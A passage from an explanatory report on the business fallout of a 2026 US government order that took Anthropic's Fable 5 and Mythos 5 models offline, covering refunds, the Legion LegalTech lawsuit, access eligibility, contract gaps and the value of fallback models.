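| Other Mythos 5 partners, in the US and abroad | Mythos 5 | After 30 June |

Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed the model's return to Bedrock with a test on 1 July, and GitHub (2026) announced its return to Copilot the same day.

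Most customers therefore went without Fable for 18 full days. By comparison, an ordinary fault at the model's provider on 16 July disrupted Fable in Copilot for four and a half hours, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). An average of 1.4% of requests failed during that disruption, with a peak of about 31%. The June shutdown lasted almost a hundred times as long and stopped every request.

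Even so, the immediate damage was probably modest. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) considered the impact on organisations limited because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Some had never started using Fable. Organisations with Copilot had to switch the model on and agree that Anthropic could keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days (GitHub, 2026), a condition that did not apply to Copilot's other Claude models.

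A shutdown would harm customers more if they had used the model for six months. By then they would have adjusted their software to the model's behavior, promised results to their own customers and perhaps forgotten how to do the work without it. The June shutdown doesn't show how serious that harm would be.

### Refunds and credits

Anthropic apologised to customers and reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. To get one, they had to cancel by 20 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), which cites Forbes. Fable returned after that date, so subscribers who waited to see whether it would return missed the deadline. Under Anthropic's normal rules, set out in *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, customers in Britain and the European Economic Area may get a refund within 14 days of buying a plan,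 reduced according to how much they have used it.

When Fable came back, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After that they would have to buy credits. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out that this was less time than Anthropic had first offered. The company later extended the period to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

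The terms improved again on 20 July, when Anthropic made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive subscriptions and gave other paying users a one-time $100 credit. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes this to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, subscribers gained more from that competition than from any compensation for the shutdown.

These offers were for subscribers, but a business that had sold a service based on Fable could lose far more than the price of a subscription.

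### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

One such business, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, took the government to court. It sells lawyers software that uses AI to draft pleadings, motions and requests for evidence from the case documents they upload, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Legion is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada.

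Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, Legion asked the court to set aside the export order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop the government from enforcing the order during the case. Anthropic was not a party.

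Legion said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export-control and emergency-powers law. It also argued that all frontier models can review code and find flaws, so the jailbreak was no reason to single out Anthropic's, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

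Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could not regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. A federal court normally grants a preliminary injunction only if money can't repair the harm later, so a company seeking one has a strong incentive to describe its losses in these terms.

The press reports suggest a smaller loss. TechRadar wrote that Legion was still building Fable into its products when the model went offline. Legion's software had presumably run on something else until 9 June, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Legion probably lost development time more than an existing service. Its competitors had also lost Fable and could gain an advantage only by using other models better. The argument about competition would have been much stronger if Anthropic had managed to restore Fable for Americans alone, because Legion's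 Canadian developers would then have been at a disadvantage against a team made up only of Americans.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed this on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court did not rule on that question or on whether API access is an export.

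An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it. HSF Kramer concludes that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster results by cooperating with officials than by suing. That makes sense for a developer, which can offer the government a better safeguard. Legion had nothing comparable to offer, so it could only sue or wait.

### Delay and exclusion

OpenAI's customers outside the approved group had to wait until July for GPT-5.6. The delay seems to have been short, since by mid-July Willison was already describing GPT-5.6 Sol as serious competition for Fable. It didn't break any products, because these customers had not yet built any on the model. The excluded companies lost whatever they would have done with the model in those weeks, but that loss is very hard to measure.

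The June order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, so this only became apparent when the government let American organisations have Mythos 5 back first. The shutdown also interrupted work to make the models safer. The Next Web reported that AISI, the British testing institute, was evaluating them when it lost access.

Conditional access can divide teams within a multinational company. HSF Kramer notes that staff in the United States may have a tool they aren't allowed to share with foreign colleagues. According to Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, law firms might have to decide which lawyers can use a model based on their citizenship instead of their role.

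Suppose an American software company has a team of twelve engineers, four of them Canadians in Toronto, and the government limits Heron to US persons. The eight Americans can keep using it, but the company's lawyers would have to decide whether the Americans may send Heron's output to the Canadians or show it in a meeting they attend. A cautious company might end access for the whole team, as Anthropic did for all its customers.

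### The cost of proving eligibility

To give access only to people who are allowed to have it, a company has to keep records of who they are. Much of the cost is fixed. If legal advice and a new sign-in system cost $20,000, that comes to $20 per employee at a company with 1,000 employees and $2,000 at a company with ten.

Checking too much is also risky. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that its export-control checks discriminated against non-citizens, partly by demanding foreign passports from permanent residents. An employer that hurried to sort its staff under an order like June's could easily make the same mistake.

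Developers need staff to prove that their models are eligible. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. After the shutdown, it also promised a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. A company of Anthropic's size can spare the staff, but a smaller developer with a similar model might have to delay its next one. The published accounts don't include the cost of this work or the value of the sales Anthropic lost in June.

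Companies that sell products based on a frontier model might one day need their own licences. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the June letter, any company whose cloud product gives foreigners access to AI outputs could need one, and that tools for finding software flaws were the most exposed. The firm also offered a narrower reading, in which the government was concerned only about the models' offensive abilities. Mayer Brown was warning about how officials might extend the letter's reasoning, and Fable was back on sale worldwide a day later.

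### Why contracts and continuity plans help so little

If a supplier fails to deliver, the customer can usually claim a credit or damages, or ask a court to make the supplier perform. These remedies don't work well when the law forbids the supplier to deliver. A judge won't order Anthropic to commit an export offence, and Anthropic can say that it did not break the contract, which probably allowed it to stop supplying the customer.

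Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) says most agreements with AI providers contain broad terms that permit suspension for regulatory compliance. Gartner says most were not written with a suspension by a government in mind. Both can be true, because a contract can let the provider suspend service without specifying whether the customer still owes minimum monthly payments, gets a refund of money paid in advance, or can leave for a competitor.

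Even a full refund would cover little of the loss. Suppose a company pays $2,000 a day for Heron and earns $40,000 a day from a service built on it. A refund for 18 days comes to $36,000, or 5% of the $720,000 in lost income.

Depending on how its contracts are worded, a company in the middle of the chain may owe compensation to its customers but have no claim against its supplier. Heron's developer can tell the Toronto firm that the law prevents it from supplying the model. The Toronto firm may not be able to give the hospitals the same excuse, because no law prevents it from scanning their software with a different model.

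Continuity plans have a similar gap. Companies typically plan for a technical fault that lasts for hours, and keep a second copy of the service in another region or with another cloud company. A second copy didn't help in June, because Amazon withdrew the models in all regions and the other resellers withdrew them too. Planning also requires a rough idea of when the service will return, and nobody could give customers a date. SC Media UK reported the view that firms have rarely stress-tested their dependence on AI models because, until recently, they had little reason to.

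Customers can negotiate better contracts, although small customers may have to accept the provider's standard terms. The most useful terms would release them from minimum payments during a suspension, refund advance payments, and let them leave without penalty after, say, ten days. The provider could also promise to pass on any official notice within an hour and to keep the previous version of the model available if the law allows. The Toronto firm also needs its hospital contracts to let it switch models at short notice. Mishcon de Reya adds that banks, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure should expect regulators to ask about their dependence on one foreign provider.

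A contract can't create a transition period that the government refuses to give, and the June letter gave none.

### What a place on the list is worth

A government that approves customers one at a time also affects competition between them. The value of approval depends on how the customer uses the model. A bank that uses Heron early to repair its own systems becomes safer without taking business from another bank, but a security company that uses Heron to serve clients can take clients from a competitor that is still waiting for approval.

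Suppose two security companies compete for 20 hospital contracts in one month, each contract worth $50,000 a year. Normally they win ten each. If one company gets Heron a month early and wins 13, the three extra contracts bring in $150,000 a year. If hospitals keep a supplier for three years, the head start is worth $450,000 in revenue, and the other company loses the same amount even though its staff may be just as good.

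The terms of access can limit the advantage a security company gains from using a model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict building their models into products. These restrictions reduce the company's advantage, but they also make its access less useful to the hospitals it could have protected.

If the criteria were public, a company waiting for access could work out how to qualify. It might learn that it needs a $60,000 security audit and decide that the audit is worth the money. If the criteria are secret, it could pay for the audit and still be refused without learning why. Large companies can reduce this uncertainty by asking officials they already know. A start-up usually has no such contacts, and can't tell investors when it will have the model its product needs.

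Stan reported that in September more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a related complaint about the unpublished White House framework. Open models are reportedly exempt from the review for now. If officials end the exemption, open-source developers who were not at the August meeting will face rules they haven't seen.

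These are good reasons to expect harm to small companies, but they are predictions. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare companies that got early access with similar ones that applied but were refused, but the government hasn't published the names of either group.

Forecasts of wider damage are just as uncertain. Stefanie Kam, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said in June that a sweeping directive risked pushing innovation offshore, but that American firms could adapt to a narrow one, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. The order was sweeping but short-lived, so it didn't really test either part of the prediction.

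### What a fallback is worth

A company can't prevent a shutdown, but it can prepare another way to do the work. Suppose it earns $40,000 a day from a workflow that depends on Heron, and the government cuts off access for 18 days. Without a fallback, the company loses $720,000. A tested fallback that preserves 80% of the income would save $576,000 of that. If the chance of such a shutdown is 10% a year, the fallback saves an average of $57,600 a year.

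The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Value of the fallback per year |
|---|---|
| None | $57,600 |
| The chance of a shutdown is 3% | $17,280 |
| Half the lost income would have gone on costs that also stop | $28,800 |
| There is a one-in-four chance that the same order stops the fallback too | $43,200 |
| Nobody has tested the fallback, and it takes six days to get working | $38,400 |

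Testing alone is therefore worth $19,200 a year in this example. The chance of a shutdown is the least certain figure, because the government has taken a frontier model offline only once, and nobody can calculate a reliable yearly rate from one event. It is easier to calculate how likely a shutdown must be for the fallback to pay for itself. If the fallback costs $20,000 a year, that chance is about 3.5%. A manager may not know the exact chance of a shutdown but can probably judge whether it is higher than that.

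The calculation understates the value of a fallback because it omits customers who leave for good. It also omits the fallback's usefulness during ordinary faults, sudden price rises and model retirements, all of which are more common than export orders.

### Choosing a second supplier

Many large companies already use several models. Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 81% of the companies used at least three model families in testing or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

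The survey came out in January, so the June shutdown can't have caused the increase. The survey also doesn't show how many companies could survive a similar shutdown, because a company may use one model for programming and another for customer service without ever having tried to swap them. And it covers very large companies, which can afford more suppliers than a firm like Legion.

The choice of backup model depends on which restriction a company is worried about. The table shows whether each kind of backup would keep running, but not whether it would do the job as well as the original model.

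| Backup | If one model goes offline | If one developer's whole range does | If foreigners lose all top-tier American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model from another cloud company | No | No | No |
| An older model from the same developer | Yes | No | Probably |
| A top-tier model from another American developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| An open-weight model on the company's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

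In June an older Claude model was enough to keep many services running. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* (2026) nevertheless says that returning to a provider's earlier model is rarely enough for critical work, and calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability". That seems too strong for most companies, and Gartner sells advice on the problem. Futurum Group's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* is more careful. It says the danger is depending on one closed model with no fallback, and that the order doesn't make American suppliers unreliable in general.

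An American company that needs Heron for routine drafting could reasonably settle for an older model. The Toronto firm has more reason to keep an open-weight model ready, because an order barring foreigners could cut off its access to every top-tier American model at once. The firm would have to pay for servers, or arrange to rent them quickly, and accept that the open-weight model may miss flaws Heron would find.

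### Making the switch work

Instructions that work well with one model often work badly with another. A company can make switching easier by keeping its prompts in its own files and connecting to each model through a small piece of software that it controls. It then has to change only that software when it switches providers. This reduces performance somewhat, because the company may have to avoid features that only one provider offers.

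The Toronto firm also needs its own tests. It could keep 200 pieces of hospital software with known flaws and run both Heron and the backup on them every month. If Heron finds 190 of the flaws and the backup finds 160, the firm knows roughly what it would lose by switching. If most of the flaws the backup misses are in infusion pump software, the firm can arrange for a person to check that software during a shutdown.

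An automatic switch to a weaker model can be worse than an error message. If Heron went offline and the scanner used an older model without telling anyone, a hospital might read "no flaws found" and delay a repair. Gartner advises customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback and to decide in advance which tasks can move to another model, which should go to people and which should stop.

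Finally, a company should know who uses each model, from which country and for what work. For most models, a list of accounts, locations and projects is enough. Legion could have used such a list to find out in minutes which developers the June order affected. Nationality is more sensitive, so a company should ask for it only when a rule requires it, accept any document the rule allows, and keep the answers from people who make hiring decisions.
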